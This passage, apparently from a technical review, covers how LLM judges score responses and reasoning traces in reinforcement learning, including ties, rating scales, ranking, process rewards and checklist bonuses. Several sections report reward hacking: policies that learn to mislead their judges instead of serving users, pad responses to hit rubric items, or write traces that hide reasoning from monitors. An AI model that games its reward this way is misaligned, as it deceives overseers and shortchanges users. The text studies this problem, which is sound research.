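Asking the judge for verdicts on all the criteria in one call, which developers sometimes do to save computation, can produce many more ties. On the science questions, this raised the small Qwen judge's tie rates from 32.5% to 57.0% for one policy and from 26.3% to 63.6% for the other, and up to a third of groups became uniform. The small judge also became more lenient, especially on criteria in the early and middle parts of the rubric. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, the tie rate never rose by more than 7 percentage points.

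More ties don't always lead to a worse policy, though. When gpt-oss-20b judged the 1.7B policy's medical responses without writing critiques, the tie rate doubled from 34.8% to 69.4%. The trained policy scored 0.262 and 0.323 on the two medical tests, compared with 0.261 and 0.321 when the judge wrote critiques. This is only one case, with tie rates from a single run, but it suggests that the policy had learned little from the extra score differences when the judge wrote critiques, or that the remaining differences were enough to train it.

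### True or false, or 0 to 10

A true-or-false rubric allows only a few different rewards. The dinner rubric described earlier has three criteria, so there are eight possible sets of verdicts, and any two menus with the same verdicts tie. One criterion, worth 2 of the 8 positive points, requires a cooking time for every dinner. A menu that gives times for two of its seven dinners fails it, just like a menu that gives none, and both get 0.75 if they lose no other points. If the judge could rate each criterion from 0 to 10, it might give the first menu a 3 for cooking times, which would raise that menu's reward to (6 + 0.3 × 2) / 8 = 0.825.

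Zhang and colleagues compared these two formats in 16 matched cases, covering two policies, two judges and four tests. A stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, scored the trained policies from 0 to 1. Ratings reduced the tie rate in all eight training set-ups, and the policies trained with them scored higher in 10 of the 16 cases. The second result is weak evidence on its own, because if the two formats were equally good and the cases independent, ratings would do better in at least 10 of 16 cases about 23% of the time. The average gain was only about 0.007.

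Ratings led to the better policy in seven of eight cases with gpt-oss-20b as the judge, but in only three of eight with the small Qwen judge. A weak judge may not reliably tell a 6 from a 7, in which case a finer scale adds differences between scores but little information.

Ratings were not consistently more accurate either. Measured against the combined judgments of three stronger models, gpt-oss-20b was less accurate with ratings than with true-or-false verdicts in all four set-ups, although training on its ratings usually produced the better policy. The small Qwen judge was more accurate with ratings in three of its four set-ups, yet training on its ratings usually produced the worse policy. Part of this mismatch may arise because the two kinds of accuracy are not quite comparable. A rating of 8 where the stronger models gave 10 counts as 80% accurate, while a true-or-false verdict is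 either right or wrong.

The order of the judge's verdict and critique also mattered. In 12 of the 16 cases, policies did best, or tied for best, when the judge gave its verdict first and explained it afterwards. The paper suggests that a mistaken critique can lead a weak judge to a mistaken verdict, which would explain why putting the critique first did worse. It doesn't explain why the verdict followed by a critique also did better than the verdict alone, since a critique written afterwards can't change the verdict. The instructions differed slightly between the formats, and some of the gaps are small enough to be chance.

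### Comparing responses instead of grading them

Finer grades help only if the judge uses the whole scale. In *QUEST*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained agents that search the web and write reports with citations. At first, a judge scored each criterion for an open-ended report as 0, 0.5 or 1. The total score was about 1 in roughly half of cases, so the judge often could not separate a good report from a poor one. The team suspects that a judge tends to score generously when it has nothing to compare a report with.

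The team then had the judge compare each report with one from a stronger model and score it 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The policy was still much weaker than that model and lost almost every comparison, so the scores were again bunched together, this time near 0 rather than at the top of the scale as with the first method.

In the final design, the judge reads both reports together and gives each a score from 0 to 10 on every criterion. The weighted totals, on a scale from 0 to 1, then give a relative score:

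> relative score = policy's total / (policy's total + reference report's total)

If the policy's report gets 0.72 and the reference gets 0.78, the relative score is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.78) = 0.48. A narrow loss now scores higher than a large one.

But the team converted this fine score into one of five rewards so that small fluctuations in the score wouldn't affect training. Relative scores of at least 0.5 got a reward of 1, scores in the next three bands, each 0.025 wide, got 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and anything below 0.425 got 0. The report in the example would get 0.75. The bands remove the effect of small fluctuations for most reports, but two reports with relative scores of 0.499 and 0.501 still get rewards of 0.75 and 1.

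A second part of the reward breaks ties with new information. Another model checks the cited web pages, and up to a quarter of a report's reward depends on what share of its citations support its claims. If two reports both get 1 for quality but have 60% and 90% of their citations supported, their final rewards are 0.90 and 0.975. This difference is based on evidence from outside the report, so it is probably more reliable than a difference of a tenth of a point in a judge's overall score. However, Xie and colleagues describe the two earlier scoring methods only as unsuccessful preliminary attempts and don't report results for policies trained with each, so the size of the benefit isn't clear.

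*RankBuffer* (2026) goes further and removes ties completely. For every prompt, it stores a few earlier responses in order of quality. The judge reads these and decides where a new response belongs among them. Suppose there are four stored dinner plans and three new ones all fall between the second and the third. A further call to the judge then ranks those three. The result is a complete ranking of the group, which a formula converts into evenly spaced rewards:

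> reward = −1 + 2 × (number of responses ranked below it) / (group size − 1)

With eight responses, the rewards run from −1 to +1 in steps of about 0.29. During training, the method adds new responses to the stored set and drops stored ones that no longer help separate the policy's output, so the scale changes as the policy changes.

In the experiments, Qwen3 8B trained on 1,000 prompts for 200 steps, with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model as judge. The table shows the average over four chat and writing benchmarks.

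| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 35.0 |
| GRPO with separate grades | 53.1 |
| DAPO with separate grades | 53.4 |
| *RankBuffer* without the second ranking step | 54.3 |
| *RankBuffer* | 57.3 |

Training with any of these rewards produced most of the improvement, but ranking scored almost 4 points higher than the best result from separate grades. Without the second step, responses in the same interval tied and the policy lost 3 of those points, so breaking the ties seems to have helped. The second step accounted for only about 16% of the judge calls.

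The same Qwen model judged both the training and the benchmarks, so part of *RankBuffer*'s gain may come from a closer fit to that judge's scoring. A complete ranking also ignores how much the responses in a group differ in quality. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the best of eight responses always gets an advantage of about +1.43 and the worst about −1.43, whether the menus range from excellent to dangerous or are all equally good. When they are all equally good, the ranking is mostly error. *RankBuffer*'s results suggest that useful differences outweighed such errors on its prompts, but this may not hold for prompts where most responses are about equally good.

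*RankBuffer* also tested Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division by the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO averaged 45.7, well below GRPO, whereas Li and colleagues had found that leaving out the division helped on open-ended requests. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Dr. GRPO's smaller updates may have made less progress in 200 steps.

### Judges that agree equally well but train differently

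A fine scale is of little use if the scores are wrong. Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale tested whether a judge's accuracy predicts how well it trains a policy. They used gpt-oss-120b as the reference judge and treated its grades as correct. It graded about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller Qwen3 judges on those grades. The smaller judges then provided the rewards for training three policies, and the reference judge graded the policies during training. The gap between the small judge's scores and the reference judge's scores shows how far a policy has exploited mistakes in its reward.

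The non-reasoning judges learned to output a grade directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning and grades. They then went through reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 − (difference in grades)²/81, so giving a 6 where the reference judge gave an 8 would earn 0.95.

The team measured agreement with the reference judge on 738 responses using Krippendorff's alpha. Multiplied by 100, this statistic is 100 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

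| Judge | Agreement with the reference judge | What happened to the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the reference judge | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning learned by imitation first | 85.9 | High scores from the reference judge |
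| 8B, reasoning learned by imitation first | 89.3 | High scores from the reference judge |

In the rows marked "reward hacking", the small judge gave the policies high grades but the reference judge did not. Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually received the maximum score of 9 from their training judge, while their scores from the reference judge fell. With larger judges, the reference scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell. A penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't prevent the fall either.

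Agreement with the reference judge didn't predict which judges would fail. The 14B judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table, yet the policies trained against it learned to exploit it. The two 4B reasoning judges had agreement scores within a point of each other, but only one of them failed.

This is possible because the agreement test used responses from a fixed collection of models. If a judge wrongly gives a 9 to one kind of bad response that makes up 1 in 1,000 of the test set, the error would barely change its agreement. But a policy in training produces many responses, and each time it produces one of that kind, the high reward makes the next one more likely, so these responses can become common during training.

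Longer reasoning helped when the team trained 8B judges to imitate the reference judge at three levels of effort, which produced about 43, 200 and 982 tokens of reasoning per grade. Agreement with the reference judge rose from 79.9 to 86.0 and then 89.3. Policies trained with the low-effort judge showed the most reward hacking, and those trained with the high-effort judge got the best scores from the reference judge. But reasoning alone was not enough, because judges that learned to reason without being trained on how the reference judge reached its grades also failed.

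The high scores in the last two rows are also less encouraging than they look. The reference judge's scores for these policies rose slowly for most of training, then rose sharply after about 700 to 1,000 steps. When the researchers read more than 100 responses from a Llama policy trained with the 4B judge, they found that the policy had learned a consistent way to mislead judges instead of doing what users asked. The reference judge still rewarded these responses after the researchers changed the judge's instructions to guard against them.

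The strategy also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. With GPT-4.1 as judge, this 8-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, close to the 92.4% of OpenAI's much stronger o3, but 39.1% on the difficult prompts. A similar policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of responses, scored about as well as o3 on both parts, again by misleading the judge. The policies built on the two Qwen models did worse on Arena-Hard, so the problem may depend partly on the starting model.

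The reasoning judges reproduced the reference judge's preferences, as intended, and did so accurately enough that a policy could find and exploit the reference judge's own weaknesses. A more accurate proxy can remove the errors that the small judge adds, but not those in the standard it learned from.

### Over-optimisation

*Over-optimisation* occurs when training keeps raising a proxy reward after the quality it stands for has started to fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), and Liu and colleagues based their experiment on that work. The earlier study also used a reference scorer in place of human judgement, and also found that the training reward rose while the reference score fell. Judges have become much more capable since 2023, but the same pattern still appears with non-reasoning judges.

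Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) encountered two versions of the problem in *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on open-ended science questions with reference answers. The scorer, another small Qwen model, read only the final response.

In the first version, the scorer marked the policy's final answer right or wrong by comparing it with the reference. An early scorer accepted meaningless placeholders as correct answers, and the policy soon wrote almost nothing else. The team then instructed the scorer to check that the answer was complete and meaningful, but it was still sometimes too strict and sometimes too lenient. It gave 0 to a tumour description that lacked only secondary details, and 1 to a list of possible conditions that matched only one of the four in the reference.

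The second version used a rubric with true-or-false verdicts and a weighted average. The policy learned to write long responses that touched on as many criteria as possible, without necessarily solving the problem. After 100 steps, its responses averaged more than 8,192 tokens. A policy trained on questions with automatic checks averaged about 6,300 tokens and improved more.

The team's method combined the two by adding a check of the final answer to the rubric. This check had a weight of 4, while even an essential rubric criterion had only 1, so a response with a wrong answer could rarely get more than half marks. The table compares the three methods on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions that can be graded without a judge. The spread is the standard deviation of the rewards for 1,000 responses.

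| Reward | Spread | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | | 47.5 |
| Right or wrong | 0.12 | 42.7 |
| Rubric | 0.10 | 48.7 |
| Rubric and final-answer check | 0.24 | 50.8 |

The spread of 0.12 is a sign of failure. The paper reports that the average right-or-wrong reward was high. Because that reward is always 0 or 1, a high average with this spread means the scorer marked about 98% of responses correct. Almost every pair of responses would then tie, even though the policy had become worse at science.

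Chen and colleagues attribute the success of the combined reward partly to its larger spread, which they say gives GRPO a more informative signal. A larger spread alone can't explain the success, because GRPO divides by the spread within each group, so stretching the same scores would change nothing. A larger spread helps if it comes from real differences in quality rather than from errors. It probably did here, because the added points depended on whether the answer was right. The dinner plan has no reference answer to check, so the same remedy isn't available for it.

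### Do benchmark scores predict human votes?

All of these studies used models or answer keys to evaluate the trained policies, but Frick, Li and colleagues used human votes in *Preference Proxy Evaluations*. They used each of nine reward models from 2024 to train a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Llama wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and each copy learned from the responses its reward model preferred, through direct preference optimization (DPO). The team then put the trained policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous responses, and collected 12,190 votes.

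A reward model's accuracy on pairs of responses that people had compared was the best predictor of these votes. This table shows each reward model's accuracy on the harder prompts in that collection and the Arena score of the policy trained with it.

| Reward model | Accuracy on human choices, harder prompts | Arena score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 66.6% | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 64.6% | 1209 |
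| InternLM2 7B | 62.1% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 59.1% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 60.6% | 1189 |
| Skywork 8B | 62.4% | 1176 |
| Skywork 27B | 56.6% | 1173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 61.0% | 1173 |
| Nemotron 340B | 59.3% | 1172 |

The correlation between the two columns is about 0.7, which is fairly strong but uncertain with only nine reward models, and there are clear exceptions. OffsetBias was less accurate than Skywork 8B but trained a better policy. The starting model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, had an Arena score of 1178, so four of the nine reward models produced no measurable improvement. One of the four was Skywork's 27B model, which ranked first on RewardBench. On the harder prompts, it predicted human choices less accurately than a baseline that favours longer responses, which was right 59.8% of the time.

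The differences between the policies are modest. The best and worst are 44 points apart, which on the Arena's usual scale means that people would prefer the best to the worst about 56% of the time. Reinforcement learning might have produced larger differences and more over-optimisation, because it samples new responses throughout training. The DPO policies learned from a fixed set of responses, so they had less opportunity to learn to exploit the reward models' mistakes.

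Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's score in its weakest categories predicted the votes better than its average score did. For accuracy, the correlation peaked at 0.80 near the low end of the category scores. They suggest that a policy can exploit weakness in any one area, such as coding or following instructions. This fits the Meta and Yale results, in which average agreement also did not reflect the errors that mattered in training. So developers choosing a scorer should probably look at where it fails as well as how often, and test it on responses from the policy they are training.

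### What a better scorer cannot separate

A more accurate scorer reduces noise, so training needs fewer examples. In the earlier case, careful traces lead to a suitable menu 90% of the time and careless ones 60% of the time. Suppose a judge labels each menu suitable or unsuitable and mislabels a fixed share of them at random. The table shows how many pairs of menus are needed before the average difference in score is twice its standard error.

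| Success rate, careful and careless | Judge never wrong | Wrong 10% of the time | Wrong 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | about 15 | about 27 | about 54 |
| 90% and 88% | about 2,000 | about 4,800 | about 10,800 |
| 90% and 90% | no number is enough | no number is enough | no number is enough |

Reducing the judge's error rate from 20% to 10% cuts the number of pairs needed by half or slightly more. A finer scale can have a similar effect if it separates excellent menus from barely suitable ones and if careful traces produce more of the excellent ones. The calculation assumes that errors are random, though, and more examples don't average out a consistent bias.

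The last row is a case of indifference, which more accurate scores can't fix. If two traces lead to the same responses equally often, even a perfect scorer of responses gives them the same average score. Forcing a ranking doesn't help either, because a judge that must rank two outputs with the same seven dinners will choose arbitrarily. With eight outputs, the winner's advantage would be about 0.41 higher, but the careless trace would win as often as the careful one.

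A better scorer can still catch problems that a weaker one misses, such as the nuts in pesto that the judge overlooked. But if no household in the training prompts has an allergy, a better scorer can't teach the model to check for one, because checking doesn't change the menus being scored.

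## Can a judge score the reasoning as well?

An LLM judge can easily read a reasoning trace, but developers first have to decide what good reasoning looks like for an open-ended task such as planning a dinner. Liu and colleagues at Nankai University defined it with a short checklist for each prompt. They found that a small bonus for traces that covered the checklist somewhat improved the final responses of five small policies. Grading reasoning began earlier, in mathematics, where mistakes are much easier to define.

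### Step-by-step marking in mathematics

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) compared feedback on final answers with feedback on individual steps. Feedback on final answers alone kept the number of wrong answers low and needed fewer labels. Feedback on the steps, or something close to it, helped reduce mistakes in the reasoning.

To label the steps, an annotator looked for the first step that was wrong, or that made the correct answer unreachable unless the solver went back and revised it. That step and all later ones counted as incorrect, and earlier ones as correct. *AutoPRM* (2024) also adopted this rule. For example, a policy working out how much of $90 is left after seven dinners at $12 each might write 7 × 12 = 82, then 90 − 82 = 8. Both steps count as incorrect, although the subtraction in the second is right.

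A process reward model trained on such labels can score the steps of new solutions. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used far more labels, which marked steps as good, neutral or bad. *OpenPRM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists about 10,000 human labels for the 2022 study and 800,000 for OpenAI's. According to *PRO-Step* (2026), Lightman's team was the first to show that checking steps independently improves mathematical reasoning.

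Expert labels are slow and expensive to collect, so later teams automated the labeling. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes the usual method, in which a solution is cut off after some step and a model finishes it many times to see how often it reaches the right answer. If 15 of 16 continuations reach the correct answer of $6 after "7 × 12 = 84", but only one of 16 does after "7 × 12 = 82", the first step gets a much better label. The label measures the step's value, meaning how likely it is to lead to the right answer, rather than whether the step itself is correct.

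The survey by Liu and colleagues reports that process reward models often beat outcome reward models at picking the best of several solutions or guiding a search. Their advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where outcome rewards sometimes do better and noisy step scores can lead to severe reward hacking. *VeriGate* (2026) warns of similar problems when policies are trained directly on step scores.

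### What is a correct step in a dinner plan?

Uesato and colleagues suggest, as a general rule, using outcome feedback when a reliable and complete measure of the result exists, and process feedback otherwise. By that rule, developers should want process feedback for open-ended tasks, but those are also the tasks where it's hardest to say which step is wrong.

Some steps in the dinner trace do have a right answer. Anyone can check whether the seven prices add up to $84 and whether pesto usually contains nuts. *PRO-Step* trains a judge for a related case, in which a policy reasons with retrieved documents and each step has to be logically valid and supported by those documents. A judge like that could check the claim that store-bought curry paste often carries nut warnings.

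The steps that shape the menu are mostly choices, though. "I'll count the chicken over two nights" is neither true nor false, but it is a good idea if soup appears on Tuesday and the family eats leftovers. "I'll include fish once" could just as well be "twice". These steps also have no obvious equivalent of the first significant error, because a policy can recover from nearly any choice. Even a trace that leaves out the allergy for its first ten lines does no harm if the policy accounts for it before settling on the meals. The Nankai team concludes that a judge should look at whether the whole trace accounts for what the user wants, the constraints and the trade-offs.

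*VersaPRM* (2025) found that process reward models trained on maths do poorly in other domains. On law questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, weighting the votes with a maths model improved on a plain majority vote by 1.3%, compared with 7.9% for a model trained on many subjects. Those questions have an answer key, but the chat pairs in RewardBench don't. On the chat pairs, a process reward model for maths picked the better response 62.3% of the time in the *OpenPRM* tests, while ordinary reward models did so at least 95% of the time.

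### Valuing a sentence by where it leads

*OpenPRM* carries the continuation-counting idea over to open-ended tasks by replacing the answer key with reward models. The team sampled 64 responses to each prompt, split them into sentences, and merged sentences that were nearly identical. This produces a tree in which responses with the same opening share a branch. Each sentence then gets the average score of the complete responses that pass through it:

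> value of a sentence = sum of the scores of the responses that contain it at that point / number of those responses

Suppose 20 of the 64 dinner plans open with roast chicken and have an average score of 0.8, while 10 open with steak and average 0.6. The chicken opening becomes the chosen item in a preference pair, and the steak opening becomes the rejected one. The team trained existing reward models on such pairs with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

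One of these models, InternRM, improved from 87.6% to 91.1% on RewardBench. Training it on pairs of complete responses instead gave 88.4%, so most of the gain seems to come from the sentence-level pairs. The correlation between its scores and response length fell from 0.37 to 0.05. Llama 3.1 8B's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 34.6% to 35.8% when *OpenPRM* picked the best of 16 complete responses, and to 39.9% when it chose among partial responses after every sentence.

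The team didn't use these scores to train a policy, and the sentences came from responses written for the user, not from hidden traces. Developers could apply the same averaging to traces, which might reduce the noise in final scores. But an average of outcome scores adds no information about the reasoning, so it would repeat the reward model's mistakes and couldn't distinguish between two steps that lead to equally good menus.

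### How the Thinking Checklist Reward works

The Nankai team's *Thinking Checklist Reward* uses an ordinary preference pair, rather than the outcome score, as its source of information. GPT-4o reads the question and both answers, and infers what the better answer addresses that the weaker one omits. It writes these points as a checklist of things to think about, without mentioning either answer. The team prepares one checklist per prompt before training and uses it for all of that prompt's outputs.

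The training data had 13,827 prompts from BPO, a dataset that combines four collections of preferences, some from humans and some from GPT-4. The checklists averaged about five items. In a sample of 5,000 items, the most common types were the question's context (18.5%) and the user's needs (17.2%). Only 4.1% covered explicit constraints and 4.5% covered risks, although both matter a lot in a task like planning dinner for a child with an allergy.

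The preference pairs contain only answers, so GPT-4o has to guess at the thinking. If a labeller preferred a menu for its neat layout, GPT-4o would still have to turn that preference into a consideration that belonged in the policy's reasoning.

During training, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters rates the trace on every item as very poor (2), poor (4), adequate (6), good (8) or excellent (10). Its prompt contains the trace and the checklist but neither the question nor the final response. A polished menu therefore can't sway the judge, but the judge also can't notice that a trace plans for $190 instead of $90 unless the checklist gives the figure. The mean rating becomes a reward that is positive only above "adequate":

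> checklist reward = (mean rating − 6) / 4, or 0 if this is negative

The outcome reward comes from Skywork's V2 8B model, which reads only the final response. The team rescales its scores to lie between 0 and 1. Good traces tend to come with good responses, so simply adding the two rewards would partly pay twice for the same quality. To limit this, the team keeps a running ratio between them, which it updates after every output:

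> new ratio = 0.99 × old ratio + 0.01 × (checklist reward / outcome reward)

It then treats the ratio times the outcome reward as the part of the checklist reward that the final response already predicts, and keeps only what exceeds it:

> surplus = checklist reward − ratio × outcome reward, or 0 if this is negative

> total reward = 0.9 × outcome reward + 0.1 × format reward + 0.05 × surplus

The format reward is 1 if the trace and the answer are inside the right markers. The running ratio depends mostly on the last hundred or so outputs. Each training step has 1,024 outputs, eight for each of 128 prompts, so the ratio reflects only about the last dozen prompts.

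### Two traces with the same outcome score

Suppose two outputs for the dinner request both have an outcome reward of 0.6 and the right format, and the running ratio is 0.5. The first output has the careful trace, while the second has a trace that mentions every item on an invented checklist but doesn't follow up on any of them.

| | First trace | Second trace |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy risk, including hidden sources of nuts | 10 | 6 |
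| Cost of the whole week | 10 | 6 |
| Use of ingredients across several meals | 8 | 6 |
| Uncertainty about local prices | 8 | 6 |
| Mean rating | 9 | 6 |
| Checklist reward | 0.75 | 0 |
| Ratio × outcome reward | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Surplus | 0.45 | 0 |
| Bonus (0.05 × surplus) | 0.0225 | 0 |
| Total reward | 0.6625 | 0.64 |

With these numbers, a trace gets a bonus only if its mean is above 7.2. A trace that never considered the allergy might average 3, but it would get the same bonus of 0 as the second trace.

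A bonus of 0.0225 is small next to 0.64, but it determines the whole advantage in a group that is otherwise tied, because the team's training divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one of eight outputs has the first trace and seven have the second, the first gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others −0.38. A weight of 0.005 instead of 0.05 would give almost the same result. The method is meant to let training favour the careful trace when the final responses score the same.

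The judge's mistakes can have an equally large effect. Suppose all eight traces deserve a 9, but the judge rates one of them "excellent" instead of "good" on a single item. That trace's mean score rises to 9.5 and its bonus to 0.02875, so it gets an advantage of +2.65 even though it deserves the same score as the others.

Skywork's scores rarely tie exactly, so the size of the bonus relative to ordinary differences between responses also matters. The team maps Skywork's raw scores from a range of −25 to 70 onto 0 to 1, so one raw point adds about 0.0095 to the total reward. A bonus of 0.0225 therefore equals almost 2.4 raw points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, labellers would choose a response with that lead about 91% of the time. If Skywork's scores are calibrated this way, the checklist judge can reverse a fairly clear preference between two menus, despite its small weight.

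Because all the tokens in an output share one advantage, the bonus for a good trace also reinforces the menu that follows it.

### How much of the variation is judge noise?

The argument for the method relies partly on the earlier finding that GPT-4o's checklist scores varied widely among responses of similar rank. The correlation between outcome scores and checklist scores is about 0.48, so outcome scores account for about 23% of the variance in checklist scores. The Nankai team thinks the variation among similarly ranked responses reflects extra detail about the reasoning, but some of it must be error in GPT-4o's scoring.

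Having GPT-4o score every trace twice would show how much of the variance in its scores is noise. If the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.8, noise would make up 20% of their variance. The table divides up the variance for different results of this test, assuming that the outcome scores are equally repeatable and that errors in the two kinds of score are unrelated.

| Correlation between repeated scores | Noise | Shared with response quality | Real differences between traces beyond that |
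|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 23% | 77% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 29% | 51% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 38% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 46% | 4% |

The surplus is supposed to reward the quantity in the last column. That quantity is large if the judge is consistent, but almost disappears if repeated scores have a correlation of only 0.5. GPT-4o gave both scores, so their errors may also be correlated, in which case the true overlap would be smaller than the table suggests.

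The team had several judges score the traces of 500 responses with the same checklists and described the scores as "generally consistent", but gave no correlation. Even a high overall correlation wouldn't fully settle whether judges agree well enough for training. Judges can easily agree that a trace about tax law is better than one about gardening, but in training they would have to agree about eight traces for the same dinner plan, which are much more alike.

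### Results on five models

The team used DAPO, with dynamic sampling switched off, to train Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek's 7B chat model, each with and without the bonus. GPT-4.1 then compared the two policies' responses on three test sets, one with 80 prompts and two with 200 each. The first column of results is the share of wins minus the share of losses, averaged over the test sets. The intervals come from pooling all 480 prompts. The last column gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

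| Model | Lead from the bonus (points) | 95% interval | AlpacaEval, without and with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.58 | 0.21 to 16.04 | 12.74, 13.44 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10.92 | 1.88 to 17.54 | 24.05, 25.79 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.25 | 0.62 to 16.67 | 11.13, 13.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.67 | −0.63 to 15.00 | 16.85, 16.87 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 7.75 | −1.46 to 14.61 | 4.28, 5.96 |

All five leads are positive, which is stronger evidence than any one alone, but two of the intervals include zero and two others only just exclude it. The intervals account for variation in the choice of test prompts but not for variation between training runs of the same policy. Some individual results are also very close. On one of the larger test sets, Llama 3.1 8B with the bonus won 80 comparisons and lost 75. The AlpacaEval gains range from 0.02 to 1.97 points, and with about 800 prompts, each win rate has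 a standard error of around one point.

DAPO without the bonus also achieved little in this experiment. It beat the starting models by 5.75 to 12.42 points on the three test sets, about as much as the bonus then added. On AlpacaEval, four of the models gained about one point or less, and the DeepSeek model got slightly worse. The Princeton group and Yin and colleagues both reported far larger improvements on chat from Skywork rewards alone. A bonus for the trace might add less to a policy that had already learned more from its final responses.

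Language models did all the judging, with no human raters. GPT models both wrote the checklists and evaluated the results, so some of the gain could reflect their shared preferences. But Gemini 2.5 Pro also preferred the policies trained with the bonus, for all five models on the 80-prompt test set, so shared preferences are less likely to explain the whole gain. None of the five starting models was a reasoning model, so their traces in the paper's examples are only a paragraph or a short list. A trace of several thousand tokens, full of abandoned ideas, may be much harder to judge.

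### Better planning, or more items mentioned?

With the bonus, the 7B Qwen policy wrote longer outputs during training, but its final answers on AlpacaEval stayed about the same length, so the traces must have grown. Longer traces could mean better planning, or the policy could have learned that mentioning more considerations earns a higher rating.

The paper's examples include one generic plan and one that looks more useful. When a user asks about the main challenges in education, the policy trained with the bonus adds a plan to identify broad categories, give examples, consider the people affected and make sure the answer is comprehensive, which would suit almost any question. For a podcast script about music streaming, its trace adds the difficulties that streaming creates for artists, and the script then includes a segment on how little each stream pays. A policy that learns to write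 traces for a judge may also make them less informative to anyone monitoring it, which is one reason some developers give for not grading them.

### Which parts of the method matter?

On Qwen2.5 7B, the team also tried two simpler rewards for the trace. One was based on the same seven general items for every prompt, such as understanding the user's intent, and the other was a single overall rating. The prompt-specific checklists did better than both on all three test sets, so telling the judge what a particular question requires probably helps. The judge giving the overall rating also saw the user's question, so that comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the checklist.

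The team also removed the running ratio and added the checklist reward directly. The full method beat this version by 1.67 to 8.83 points. On AlpacaEval, two of the five policies trained with the direct reward had lower length-corrected win rates than policies trained without a trace reward, so a badly designed trace reward can hurt performance.

It's not obvious why the subtraction should help this much. When the surplus is positive, the total reward works out as

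> total reward = (0.9 − 0.05 × ratio) × outcome reward + 0.1 × format reward + 0.05 × checklist reward

With a ratio of 0.5, subtracting the predicted part only lowers the weight of the outcome reward from 0.9 to 0.875. In a group with equal outcome scores, it subtracts nearly the same amount from every output, so the advantages hardly change. The cut-off at zero probably matters more. It removes the bonus from traces rated only slightly above adequate, which would filter out some of the judge's noise. A fixed cut-off, such as a mean rating of 7.2, might work as well without a running ratio, but the ablation doesn't include one. Some of the difference could also be due to chance.

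### Why a reward model's failure on traces doesn't settle the question

These results need not conflict with the finding by Bhaskar and colleagues that a policy got worse when Skywork gave its trace and response a single combined score. The Nankai team used Skywork to score only the final response, which is what it was trained to score. A different judge scored the trace against explicit criteria, and that score contributed at most 0.05 of the reward. The two studies also used different starting models and tests. Together, they suggest that developers who want to reward reasoning should score it separately and against explicit criteria, though nobody has compared the two designs in one experiment.

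### Where the criteria come from

Other teams have also written criteria for reasoning. In *RiT* ("Rubrics-in-Thinking"), published in the Findings of ACL 2026, Tian, Yuan and colleagues use rubrics in reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning. Liu and colleagues place their work in the same family, but say it differs from earlier rubric methods because they derive their criteria from preference pairs and subtract the part of the score that the outcome reward predicts. *OpenPRM* also starts from preferences but has no written criteria. Its scores can show that one sentence tends to lead to better responses than another, but not that a trace left out the allergy.

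In *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026), the model being trained proposes the criteria. A verifier decides whether the trace meets each one, and the reward is the total points, rescaled to between 0 and 1. A criterion counts only if it passes a validity test on a set of sampled outputs. The Nankai checklists have no such filter, so if GPT-4o misidentified a labeller's reason for preferring one menu, the mistaken item stays in the reward for the whole run.

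*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) returns to scoring individual steps. Its rubrics list standard reasoning, known errors and exceptional insights for each problem, and the reward for a step goes only to the tokens in that step. In a dinner trace, the line that rules out pesto could then earn credit without the line about fish earning it too. But each problem needs its own rubric, and the paper notes that no public dataset pairs such rubrics with reasoning on the scale that training requires. For a dinner plan, someone would also have to decide how to treat steps like "I'll include fish once", which can't sensibly be classed as an insight or an error.

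## Can the reasoning be rewarded without a judge reading it for quality?

Developers can reward a reasoning trace without asking a judge whether the reasoning is good. Some methods reward a trace for making a known good answer more probable. Others take a judge's verdict on the response and divide the reward among the tokens by how much each influenced it. These methods don't need a checklist of good thinking like the Nankai team's, but they rely on assumptions that are hard to check for open-ended tasks.

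### Rewarding a trace for predicting a reference answer

Suppose the developers already have a good menu for the dinner request, perhaps from a person or a stronger model. The policy writes a trace as usual. Then, instead of letting it write its own menu, the developers feed it the reference menu and record the probability it gives to each token. The reward is the logarithm of the probability of the whole reference:

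> reward = ln P(reference answer, given the prompt and the trace)

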